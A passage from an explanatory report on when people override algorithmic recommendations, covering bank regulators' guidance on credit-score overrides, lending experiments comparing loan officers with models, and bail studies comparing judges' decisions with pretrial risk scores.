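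The gap does not prove discrimination either. Perhaps more of the white applicants had large deposits at the bank, which the analysts counted as a good reason to approve. But the examiner would need to know how the analysts found out about the deposits. If they asked white applicants about their savings and did not ask Black applicants, the bank treated people unequally, even though each override has a true and relevant reason in the file. The OCC named help given to some applicants and not others as a separate source of disparate treatment.

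The bulletin therefore called for clear rules on who may override a score and when, similar help for all applicants, and supervision of staff. A bank could avoid unequal exceptions by forbidding discretion, but this would not guarantee fair lending, because a variable in the model can put one group at a disadvantage even when the bank applies it identically to everyone. The OCC dealt with that risk under separate tests.

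### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because of a faulty or misused model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 bulletin and its appendix, so the bulletin's definitions of the two rates, its call for a maximum and its objection to the grey area are no longer in force. It also withdrew the agencies' main guidance from 2011 and a booklet on model risk from the OCC's handbook for examiners. The OCC's handbook on credit card lending, to which the 1997 bulletin had referred banks for a description of override reports, is not on the list of withdrawn documents.

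The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), does not mention overrides. Its closest reference is to overlays, which are adjustments a bank makes to a model's output, often for a whole group of loans at once. It also recommends comparing a model's output with what later happened, and says this helps to evaluate expert judgement when a model's design depends heavily on it. A bank could take this as a reason to track how its overrides perform, but the guidance does not suggest doing so, and the bank would have to choose its own definitions and limit.

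The guidance is not binding, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they may still act against illegal or unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks themselves) because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a conventional score that recommends refusing a car loan, but not an AI assistant that reads the same application and writes a paragraph recommending refusal, even though the loan officer has the same decision to make.

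In April the agencies also promised to ask banks and the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI. In July the request was still planned, according to a consulting firm's briefing, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already raising AI in every routine examination and asking, among other things, how banks structured human review. The regulators were collecting facts and had not demanded particular practices.

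In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", its new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, and the uses it lists include credit decisions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework distinguishes a person who approves an output before the bank uses it from a person who monitors the system and can step in. How closely people should be involved may depend on the consequences of a mistake, the system's autonomy, the volume of decisions and whether the bank can reverse them. The firm does not list a rate of disagreement among these factors, and the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

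The withdrawal of the old bulletin is defensible, but its definitions were still useful. Banks lose their own money when officers override badly, so they have a reason to track overrides without being told to, and a rule written for the scorecards of the 1990s was bound to become dated. But the definitions took little work to follow, and they let an examiner compare two banks without first working out what each had left out of its count. A bank that lets officers make exceptions also still needs records that can explain them, because the fair-lending laws remain in force.

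### Repayment reveals only half of the overrides

Because of selective labels, the invented bank will eventually learn which of the 690 people it approved against the score repaid, but not whether the 300 it declined against the score would have. The OCC noted that an applicant's creditworthiness may take 18 to 24 months to become apparent, so a manager who reviews overrides every quarter will see the override rate long before anyone knows whether even the low-side decisions were good.

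A bank can also misread the results it does get. Compliance Action suggested checking the loans that had gone bad. If officers had approved a disproportionate number of them against the score, the lender had "concrete evidence that the system works (and the loan officer doesn't)". This test is too harsh because applicants below the cut-off are riskier on average. Even an officer who picks the best of them may have a higher default rate than the bank has among its high scorers.

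Suppose that a loan earns the bank $500 if the customer repays and costs it $9,500 if the customer defaults, so the bank breaks even when 5 percent of customers default. Two percent of its ordinary approved loans default, and the model predicts an 8 percent default rate for a group of low scorers. An officer approves 100 people from that group, and 4 default. The bank earns $48,000 from the 96 who repay and loses $38,000 on the others, a profit of $10,000. The overrides were worth making even though the loans defaulted at twice the ordinary rate. If the officer had chosen 100 people from the group at random, the bank would have expected to lose $30,000.

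On the same figures, one default cancels the profit from 19 good loans, so a bank needs a different standard for each direction of override. The first section's break-even precision of 50 percent assumed that all errors cost the same. If a recommendation to decline counts as wrong when the customer would have repaid, low-side overrides need a precision above 95 percent to make money. High-side overrides need only 5 percent to break even, because refusing one customer who would have defaulted saves as much as the bank loses by refusing 19 who would have repaid. If 30 of the 300 people whom the invented bank declined against the score would have defaulted, the bank avoided losses of $285,000 and gave up profits of $135,000. It gained $150,000 overall, even though nine in ten of those refusals turned away a good customer.

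That is the bank's view. The 270 good customers would disagree, and a regulator concerned with access to credit might too.

To test its high-side overrides, the bank could approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise have rejected. If 10 percent of them default, the loans cost an average of $500 each, so thirty would cost about $15,000. But thirty loans would produce only about three defaults, too few to tell a default rate of 10 percent from the break-even rate of 5 percent. A useful test would need several hundred loans. A large lender could afford that, but a small one would have to pool results over years or with other lenders.

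Without such a test, the only mistakes the bank sees its officers make are bad approvals, so officers have the same reason as detention staff to be too strict in doubtful cases. This is a good reason to watch the high-side rate closely. Each mistaken refusal costs the bank little, but that rate is the only sign of these refusals in its records.

### Lenders who compared people with models

Random assignment avoids some of these problems. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large American car lender that randomly assigned applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. The sample was 140,000 applications, according to an earlier version of the paper. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate than the human underwriters' loans. The algorithm also charged higher interest rates, so the extra profit did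 not come only from avoiding bad borrowers.

People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. People fell behind on riskier and more complex ones, while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly steady. This is a problem for the usual division of work, in which the model handles the easy applications and an analyst takes the marginal ones, as in the OCC's grey area. At this lender, people did worst on the applications that a manager would most naturally send to them.

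The experiment does not show that the lender should forbid overrides, because it compared people who made every decision with an algorithm that made every decision. Someone who is worse than a model on average can still improve its decisions by stepping in only when she has information the model lacks. But the experiment does suggest that a lender should not assume its underwriters' judgement is valuable merely because a case is hard.

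Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, tested something closer to an override. The lenders were businesses that sell to other businesses on credit, and each used a scoring company's model to help decide how much credit to allow a customer. The researchers worked with the scoring company to give a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider that let them build their own judgement into the score. The slider led lenders to depart further from the recommended credit limits. According to Sutherland's (2021) discussion of the experiment, *Technology is changing lending*, larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders followed those departures.

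So discretion seems to have helped, but it is less clear why. Sutherland points out that where the changes occurred fits poorly with the natural explanation, that lenders had private information about their customers. Lenders made the extra adjustments mostly for newer customers rather than long-standing ones. They also made larger adjustments for listed companies than for private ones, even though a model usually has less public information about private companies. He considers whether salience might explain the results instead, since the slider may have prompted lenders to think harder about accounts they would otherwise have handled by routine.

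Private information could still have played a part. A model may be least reliable for new customers, so one phone call with a new customer might add more to the decision than ten years of acquaintance with a customer whose payment record already gives the model nearly all the relevant information. But if the benefit came from making loan officers look more closely at the case, a lender might get it from anything that does so, whether or not they override the recommendation. Allowing more overrides without prompting more thought might then achieve nothing.

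The form of the override may matter too. A loan officer who can adjust a customer's limit can raise it from $20,000 to $22,000 on a slight reason to trust them, while one who can only approve or refuse has to make a large change or none. Small adjustments limit the damage from a mistaken hunch, the same advantage capped adjustments had over full overrides in Nebraska's detention form. A lender that uses them should record their size, because 100 changes of 2 percent and 100 changes of 50 percent produce the same override rate.

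### When loan officers add value

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why people do well at one lender and badly at another. It studies a financial technology company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers receive an AI model's recommendation and make the final decision. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's advice when they used more soft information, which is hard to put in a database, such as an impression of how well an owner runs her shop. They added less when there were agency problems, meaning that an officer's interests differed from the lender's. For example, an officer who earns a bonus for each loan gains from approving a customer who will probably default after the bonus has been paid.

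In the car-loan experiment, too, the human underwriters' disadvantage was greater at thresholds where *Rise of the Machines* identifies a high potential for such conflicts. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of that paper under the same title, says that people underperformed most when they had the most to gain from strategic manipulation. A lender that wants better overrides might therefore do more by changing how it pays its officers than by changing how often they may disagree with the model.

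To measure the value that officers add, researchers have to estimate what would have happened if the lender had followed the AI, because nobody observes it. *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the small-business study, does this by multiplying the actual result by the ratio of the recommended loan amount to the actual one, according to its slides. If the AI recommended $10,000, the officer lent $15,000 and the lender made $900, the AI's hypothetical profit at the same interest rate is two-thirds of $900, or $600. The officer's contribution is the remaining $300, or 2 percent of the loan.

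This method assumes that the risk of default would have been about the same under the AI's recommendation, which is doubtful when the amounts differ a lot. Suppose the borrower defaults and the lender loses $6,000. The method assigns the AI a loss of $4,000, so the officer's decision appears to have cost $2,000. But the borrower may have defaulted because $15,000 was too much to repay. If she could have repaid $10,000, the lender would have earned $600, and the true cost of the override was $6,600. The assumption can make officers who lend more than the AI recommends look better than they are. Loans that officers refused against the AI's advice are harder to assess, because there is no result to scale.

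In an interview with ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University said that loan officers in his field experiment made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. The result supports the salience explanation of the slider experiment. It does not support a minimum override rate, because officers who examine a recommendation properly may conclude that it is right, and a quota would push them to reject it anyway.

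### When the economy changes

A model learns from past loans, so it can fail when borrowers start to behave differently. This is a possible answer to Khoei's question of why many car lenders still rely on human underwriters when research has found so many benefits from automation. Some American car lenders mostly use automated underwriting for applicants just above certain credit scores and human underwriters for those just below, which allows a comparison between similar borrowers at the same lender. The automated loans performed better before the COVID-19 pandemic, but the loans underwritten by people performed better after it began.

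The comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because the applicants on either side of a threshold are similar but not identical, and the pandemic may have affected them differently, for instance through government payments that were worth more to poorer households. Still, the explanation is plausible. An underwriter who read the news in April 2020 knew that a waiter's February payslips were a poor guide to his income in May, information that a model trained on the previous five years lacked.

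The OCC had warned of this in 1997, noting that banks had built their small-business models in prosperous times and should test them again when business conditions worsened. The agency also explained how a model can keep ranking applicants correctly while its predictions become too optimistic. In its example, a score of 200 once meant 60 good accounts for every bad one but later meant only 30, so the share of bad accounts at that score rose from about 1.6 to 3.2 percent. Higher scorers were still safer than lower scorers, so testing only the ranking would not have revealed the problem.

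In a case like that, a bank does better to raise its cut-off than to rely on overrides, because applicants at every score have become riskier and officers who each respond in their own way will treat similar people differently. Overrides are more useful when the shock hits some applicants much harder than others and the model cannot tell them apart, as when the pandemic hit waiters harder than nurses. A fixed cap would stop officers from acting on that difference when it matters most. If the override rate suddenly doubles, the bank should therefore test the model before it disciplines staff.

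### Changing the inputs to avoid an override

A loan officer who wants to approve an applicant with a low score can change the information he enters instead of overriding the score. In their slides for *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen and colleagues cite 2013 research by Berg and colleagues on loan officers' incentives to manipulate hard information, such as an applicant's recorded income, to get applications approved.

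Suppose a self-employed applicant earned $4,000 in her best recent month and $2,900 in an average one. If the loan officer enters $2,900 as her monthly income, she scores 204 and the invented bank's model does not recommend approval. He wants to make the loan, so he enters $4,000 instead. Her score rises to 212, and the model recommends approval. The bank's records show that she scored above the cut-off and that he followed the recommendation. The loan does not add to his override rate, although he used as much discretion as if he had overridden the score.

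Changing an applicant's inputs is worse for the bank than openly overriding the score. An override leaves the original score in the file, so the bank can later compare the officer's judgement with the model's. A changed input destroys that record and also distorts the evidence about how well the model works. Suppose 400 applicants score between 210 and 219 on accurate inputs, and 3 percent of them default. That is 12 defaults. If officers push another 100 people into that range and 6 percent of them default, the bank has 18 defaults among 500 loans, or 3.6 percent. An analyst may wrongly conclude that the model is deteriorating and pay for a new one, when the altered inputs caused the increase.

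Altering inputs is also a fair-lending problem. The OCC warned that disparate treatment can occur when staff describe an applicant's credit information subjectively before entering it. If an officer uses the best month for applicants he likes and the average month for others, comparing overrides will not reveal those exceptions. Some bank regulators have required banks to monitor altered inputs together with overrides.

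Some changes are honest corrections. Applicants forget to mention a second job, staff mistype figures, and a bank wants its officers to fix such errors. Honest corrections will also raise scores more often than they lower them, because applicants are more likely to point out an error that hurts them than one that helps. Changes are suspicious when they cluster among applicants just below the cut-off and stop once the score is high enough. To detect this pattern, a bank has to save the first set of inputs and every later version, along with the document that justified each change. It can then count any undocumented change that lifts an applicant over the cut-off as a low-side override.

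Without that record, a bank cannot tell whether a cap on overrides has worked. Suppose the invented bank lowers its cap, and its low-side overrides fall from 690 to 300 the next year. If the number of applicants who score between 210 and 219 rises by 350 over the same period, with no change in who applies, loan officers are probably changing the inputs to raise scores in most of the cases they would previously have overridden.

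## Bail: two studies of judges who depart from the risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends, and on what conditions, such as regular check-ins or paying money to leave jail. The judge may have a risk score, which a pretrial agency has usually calculated from arrest and court records before the judge sees the case. The judge therefore has little chance to alter the inputs but can override the result.

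Two studies have compared judges' bail decisions with risk scores, and their results seem at first to conflict. Angelova and colleagues found that nine in ten judges in one large city did worse than the score, but a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that the judge did better.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

The city, in the mid-Atlantic region, was one of the first places in the country to use a pretrial risk score. Its tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommends detention for anyone with a 6 on the new-arrest scale, about 16 percent of defendants, and release for everyone else, usually with check-ins by phone or in person.

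Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually took less than five minutes, with the defendant appearing by video from jail. Besides the scores, the report contained facts that the tool did not use, such as a description of the charge, whether the defendant had a telephone, and any warnings from the pretrial officer. The researchers could read the reports too, so they had most of the information that the judges had and the tool did not use.

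The study covers 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, or 18 percent overall. In 100 typical cases, they released eight or nine people whom the software recommended detaining and detained about ten whom it recommended releasing. They departed from the score about equally often in both directions, whereas almost all overrides by officials in New Mexico, Nebraska and Kansas were stricter. By the prison standard, the judges' override rate would be slightly above the upper limit of 15 percent, and their overrides would be close to the ideal split of half stricter and half more lenient.

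These figures count who stayed in jail, which can differ from what the judge ordered. A defendant whose bail was set at $5,000 typically had to pay a $500 deposit. Anyone who did not pay counted as detained, so a judge who expected the defendant to pay could appear to have overridden a recommendation to release.

### The same release rate

A judge may override a score because she ranks defendants differently, or because she wants to release more or fewer. A strict judge who releases the safest 70 percent will see less misconduct than a lenient judge who releases 95 percent, even if both are equally good at predicting it. To separate skill from strictness, Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate under each judge's decisions with the rate expected if the same share of defendants had been released according to the score.

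Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 people, of whom 120 miss a court date or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 15 percent. If releasing the 800 people with the lowest risk scores would have led to misconduct by 104 of them, or 13 percent, the judge's discretion made the outcome 2 percentage points worse. A judge who agreed with the score's ranking but used a different cutoff would have a difference of zero.

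This method avoids having to decide how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime. It compares the judge and the score at the same number of detentions, so whichever makes fewer errors of one kind also makes fewer of the other. Here, each detains 200 people and releases 800. If the score's releases include 16 fewer people who would commit misconduct, its detentions must include 16 more of them, and therefore 16 fewer people are jailed needlessly.

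The judge detained some of the 800 lowest scorers, so nobody saw how they would have behaved if released (the selective-labels problem again). The court's rota provided a way round this. About 60 judges took turns, day and night, all week, so defendants arrested at the same time and place came before a strict or a lenient judge more or less by luck. Judges on comparable shifts should therefore have had similar defendants on average, and what happened to people released by a lenient judge shows what would have happened to people detained by a strict one.

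The researchers began with everyone at or below a given risk score. For each judge, they calculated the share of this group that the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released. They then fitted a straight line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. For example, if the misconduct rate is 12 percent for judges who release 80 percent of low scorers and 13 percent for judges who release 90 percent, the predicted rate for a court that released them all is 14 percent. The researchers had to extend the actual line only a short way, because some judges released nearly every low scorer.

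Repeating this for a range of scores gave the misconduct rate that would have resulted from following the tool at any release rate from just under 70 to 100 percent. If the court had released everyone the tool recommended releasing, their estimated misconduct rate would have been 13.8 percent. The estimated rate for all defendants, including those recommended for detention, was 14.7 percent.

The result for any one judge still depends partly on chance. The average judge in the sample heard about 610 cases and released roughly 500 people. With a misconduct rate near 16 percent, chance alone could move that judge's rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap between judges and the score. The researchers therefore used a statistical correction to estimate what share of judges did worse than the score, and warned that their estimates for individual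 judges were generally too imprecise to be reliable.

### What the overrides did

At the judges' existing release rates, discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the score and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. These figures come from a 2023 working paper, and the article that Angelova and colleagues later published in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same 90 and 10 percent.

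The comparison with chance is the less certain of these findings because it relies on an estimate that 14.7 percent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those people committed misconduct. If the 14.7 percent is right, the rate among the detained would have been only about 9 percent, which means judges jailed safer people than they released, a remarkable failure of judgement. Within the margin of error, however, the rate among the detained could be anything from almost zero to about 20 percent. The share of judges who did worse than chance could plausibly be anywhere from around 40 percent to nearly all.

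The comparison with the score is more reliable, because some judges released almost everybody with a lower score. When the researchers extended the line only to the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the score. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society.

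There is reason for caution about the 90 percent figure because it is an estimate corrected for luck. Without the correction, a substantially smaller share of judges had a higher misconduct rate than the score. The correction assumes that judges' true performance follows a bell curve, and it pulls noisy results towards the average. Since the average judge did worse than the score, some who appeared to beat it were probably lucky. A different correction gave 92 percent, and the average harm of 2.4 points does not depend on either correction.

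The working paper adds that the city could release every defendant and have a lower misconduct rate among those released than it had with its judges. More defendants would commit misconduct, however. In a group of 1,000 defendants, the judges released 830, and about 132 of them committed misconduct. If the court had released all 1,000, about 147 would have. Deciding whether keeping 170 people out of jail justifies 15 more people committing misconduct requires a value judgement that a risk score cannot provide.

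A court that calculated override precision only from the outcomes it could see would have overestimated it. The study's figures imply that about 29 percent of defendants whom judges released against the software's advice committed misconduct, so 71 percent of these lenient overrides look correct in hindsight. The stricter overrides had no visible outcome, but if those defendants resembled others whom the software recommended releasing, only about 14 percent would have committed misconduct if released, and the judges were wrong to detain the rest. Precision across both kinds of override was about 40 percent, below the break-even of 50 percent that applies when both kinds of error are equally harmful.

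### Equal override rates, unequal skill

Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between a judge's performance and how often the judge overrode the score. The judges who beat the score and those who did not also departed from it at similar points on the risk scale and for defendants with similar records. Both groups, for example, were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than the risk score alone would suggest.

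The court could not have used an override band to distinguish the better judges from the worse ones, and capping every judge at 10 percent would have stopped good overrides along with bad ones. The differences in skill were fairly stable. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge predicted from the earlier half to do 1 point worse than the score did about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

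Because each judge's results were noisy, the researchers put a judge in the lower group only if there was at least a 90 percent chance that the judge did worse than the score. Everyone else went in the higher group, even a judge with an 85 percent chance of doing worse. Even with this generous cutoff, the higher group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the score's, while the lower group's was 3.5 points above it.

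To find the source of the difference, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the facts that the risk score used. The two groups' predicted decisions performed almost identically, and both were slightly worse than the score. The higher group's real decisions were better than the predicted ones, so these judges gained by departing from their usual habits. The lower group would have done better to apply its habits consistently, because its real decisions were worse than the predicted ones. Only about 1 point of the lower group's 3.5 points of extra misconduct was predictable from the information in the reports, and the rest looked like the result of inconsistency.

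The reports contained some clues to what each group noticed. Compared with the better judges, those in the lower group were less likely to release people who had no telephone or had an address in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, even though these facts did predict misconduct.

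The lower group was also 9.9 percentage points more likely to set money bail for defendants with the same risk score, while the higher group more often ordered drug and alcohol conditions, supervision, or no contact with a victim. This casts doubt on the claim that the better judges were better at predicting, because supervision and treatment may have prevented misconduct among people who would otherwise have committed it. Under the study's method, such a judge's results would look like skill in choosing whom to release, when they came from choosing the right conditions. The benefit would be just as real, but a court that wanted to spread it should copy her conditions rather than her overrides.

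Bad news from other cases also affected the lower group. Judges sometimes heard the case of a defendant arrested for murder, rape or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A different judge had generally released that defendant, and the case provided little information about the next one. Yet over the following four shifts, judges' release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points. The fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and too small to distinguish from zero for white defendants. The whole effect came from the lower group, and release rates had returned to normal by the fourth shift.

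In most of the additional detentions, judges overrode a recommendation to release. Misconduct among the people still released hardly changed, though the estimate is imprecise. A court that tracked its override rate weekly would see a sudden rise after such a case, and a manager might assume the judges had learned something.

Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were less likely to be in the higher group, but with only 62 judges, this pattern could easily be absent elsewhere. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, those in the higher group gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. The better judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release rates among people with the same likelihood of misconduct, so greater accuracy did not seem to reduce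 fairness.

### The trial in Dane County

Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the score, so that study cannot show whether seeing it helped. The Dane County trial could test this because it randomised whether the judge saw a risk score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial in which the judge had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person leave jail without paying a deposit. In half the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a score that uses age and criminal history, and a recommendation based on it. In the other half, only the researchers had this information.

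This design measures how often judges would disagree with a recommendation they have not seen. The table compares the Dane County cases with those from the mid-Atlantic city. "Stricter" means detention in the city and cash bail in Dane County.

| | City | Dane County, judge saw the score | Dane County, judge did not see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 37,855 | 948 | 943 |
| Recommendations for the stricter option | 16% | 35% | 36% |
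| Judge more lenient, share of stricter recommendations | 54% | 48% | 57% |
| Judge stricter, share of lenient recommendations | 12% | 11% | 15% |
| All disagreements, share of recommendations | 18% | 24% | 30% |

Judges who had not seen the recommendation agreed with it 70 percent of the time, and seeing it raised agreement to 76 percent. An administrator who knew only the 76 percent figure might conclude that judges relied heavily on the score, but most of that agreement would have happened without it.

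Comparing the overall rates is also misleading, because Dane County's judge departed from each kind of recommendation slightly less often than the city's judges did. The judge's overall rate was higher because the county's tool recommended the stricter option about twice as often as the city's, and judges reject strict advice far more often than lenient advice. If the county's tool had recommended cash bail for only 16 percent of people, and the judge had overridden each kind of recommendation at the same rate as before, the overall override rate would have been about 17 percent.

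Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who was then arrested for a new crime, or imposed cash bail on someone who would not have been arrested for one if given a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but randomisation lets researchers compare how often it happened in the two groups.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Because they were assigned at random, about the same number in each group should be people who would behave well on a signature bond, perhaps 750, though nobody knows the figure. If the judge gives signature bonds to 560 of them without the score and 570 with it, using the score has spared ten people needless cash bail. The researchers can count the 560 and the 570, because those people went home and stayed out of trouble, and they don't need to know the 750 because it cancels out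 when they compare the groups.

By this measure, the score made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. It also didn't change how often the judge was strict, since about 25 percent of people in each group received cash bail. But it may have changed which people received it. The first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. The small overall effect is consistent with *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on courts, which concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

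The trial had no group in which bail decisions followed the score alone, so the researchers could only set limits on how well that would have worked. When the score recommended a signature bond but the judge had imposed cash bail, the researchers did not know how the person would have behaved under a signature bond, so they calculated the results for the best and worst possibilities. Even allowing for this uncertainty, following the score alone would have led to needless cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did. It was not clearly better or worse at avoiding releases that ended in a new arrest.

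Whether the judge was better overall therefore depends on how much each error matters. For new crimes, the data favour the judge if one needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by an arrest. Below that ratio, the result is ambiguous. Many officials would consider the release the worse error, and for them the trial does not establish that the judge was better. The data did not clearly favour the score at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

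In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also reported results for new violent crimes. These favour the judge over the tool if a needless cash bail is considered at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent arrest. Only about 5 percent of cases led to a violent arrest, so nearly all cash bail was needless by that measure, and a tool that recommended more of it was almost certain to do worse than the judge.

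The researchers also asked Llama 3, an older openly available language model, to make the same decisions from the same information. It too imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge. They told the model to choose cash bail if the risks were "too high", without specifying a threshold. The result may mostly reflect the threshold the model used, and it is a poor guide to what current systems could do with clearer instructions.

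### Why the studies point in different directions

The most important difference between the studies is what they held fixed. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with a score-based rule that released the same share of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the recommendations unchanged, even though these were for cash bail in about 36 percent of cases and the judge imposed it in 25 percent. An invented example shows how this difference can reverse the conclusion. A court handles 1,000 people, 250 of whom would face a new arrest if given a signature bond.

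| | Cash bail | Signature bond, then a new arrest | Needless cash bail | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 165 | 165 | 330 |
| Score, as the tool recommends | 360 | 120 | 230 | 350 |
| Score, with the judge's number of cash bails | 250 | 155 | 155 | 310 |

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the judge makes fewer errors than the tool's recommendations would, 330 against 350, so banning overrides would give the court the worst result in the table. But the tool's score ranks people better than the judge does, and the problem in this example is a badly placed cut-off. If the court gave cash bail only to the 250 people with the highest scores, it would reduce both kinds of error and make 310 in total, the best result in the table.

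Dane County's tool may have had the same problem, but the trial's main comparison cannot confirm it, because the score might have done worse than the judge even with an equal number of cash bails. The earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues does suggest a misplaced cut-off. They concluded that the recommendations might be too severe unless the county considered missed court dates and new crimes very harmful.

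The tools also differed. The mid-Atlantic city had built its own, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. The Public Safety Assessment is a general tool, used in more than 40 counties according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). A score fitted to local defendants might well rank them more accurately, though neither study tested this.

Each study also makes assumptions that the other avoids. The city study assumes that a straight line can predict how detained people would have behaved if released, and that judges had only one legitimate goal. The second assumption is unusually reasonable because the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. (Nebraska's intake officers, by contrast, could detain a child who had no safe home to go to.) The Dane County trial needs neither assumption, because the researchers controlled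 who saw the score, but it assumes that the score affected defendants only through the judge's decision. That assumption would fail if a judge warned someone about a high score and the warning changed their behaviour.

Ben-Michael and colleagues made fewer assumptions, so their answer about the score alone was vaguer. The trial was also much smaller, and the published results cover only about 40 percent of the cases enrolled. They present these results as an illustration of their method until the full data are available. They also don't compare one judge with another. If the decisions in Dane County came from people like the best tenth of the city's judges, both studies could be right about judges as well as about scores.

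A court deciding how many overrides to accept can learn more from the city study about whether judges rank defendants well, and more from the trial about what happens when judges receive a score. Neither study supports a particular override rate. In both places judges rejected about half of the strict recommendations and a little over a tenth of the lenient ones, but the studies reached opposite conclusions about who decided better.

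### Recommendations as cover against blame

A risk score estimates the chance of misconduct, and a recommendation adds a decision about how much risk to accept. Kentucky introduced the two at different times, so Albright could measure the effect of the recommendation on its own.

In June 2011, a new Kentucky policy recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges already had access to the risk levels, and the formula for the score did not change, so the recommendation told them nothing new about the defendant. Judges still became about 50 percent more likely to choose lenient bail for these defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants, for whom there was no such recommendation. This suggests that the recommendation influenced judges in some way other than by informing them about defendants.

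Some of that increase arose because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which not all of them had been doing. To estimate how often they had, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. Judges seemed to have used the levels in about 80 percent of cases before the policy. After allowing for the other cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases just below the high-risk cut-off. If judges had previously been lenient in 40 of 100 such cases, they would now be lenient in 52 to 56.

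A simpler test had a similar result. Some defendants faced only minor charges and had none of the risk factors on the form. A judge should be able to see without software that these defendants are low-risk, but the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that following a recommendation shields a judge from some of the blame when someone she releases commits a violent crime. The public blames her if she made the decision on her own initiative, but some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation if she followed it. McLaughlin and Spiess, in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build a formal model around a similar idea, in which people treat the recommendation as a default and see a drawback in departing from it. A judge may then hesitate to overrule a high-risk assessment even when she doubts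 it.

The Kentucky data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they saw it as official policy on how much risk the state would accept, or because following the default took less effort. Any of these three reasons would raise the rate of lenient decisions. Telling them apart would require evidence about what judges feared, such as whether the effect was larger for crimes that attract press attention.

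Most judges still fell far short of full compliance. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent, whereas following every recommendation would have raised it by 37 points. Judges' decisions could have changed much more than the release rate did, because some defendants who now avoided money bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

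A recommendation to detain can also make judges stricter, because it protects them from blame if they detain a defendant and exposes them to blame if they release one. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tests this using partisan elections, when a judge has most to lose from a notorious mistake. It compares 17 judges who faced re-election in 2017 with 38 who did not. Just before the vote, the judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Soon afterwards they went back to their usual behaviour.

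Misconduct changed little during this period, so the additional detentions apparently did little to improve safety. Only 17 judges faced election, however, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. A court administrator who had set an upper limit on overrides would have seen these judges' overrides fall towards that limit in the months before the vote, and might have praised them for making better use of the score.

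## Medical triage: nurses, radiologists and AI priority scores

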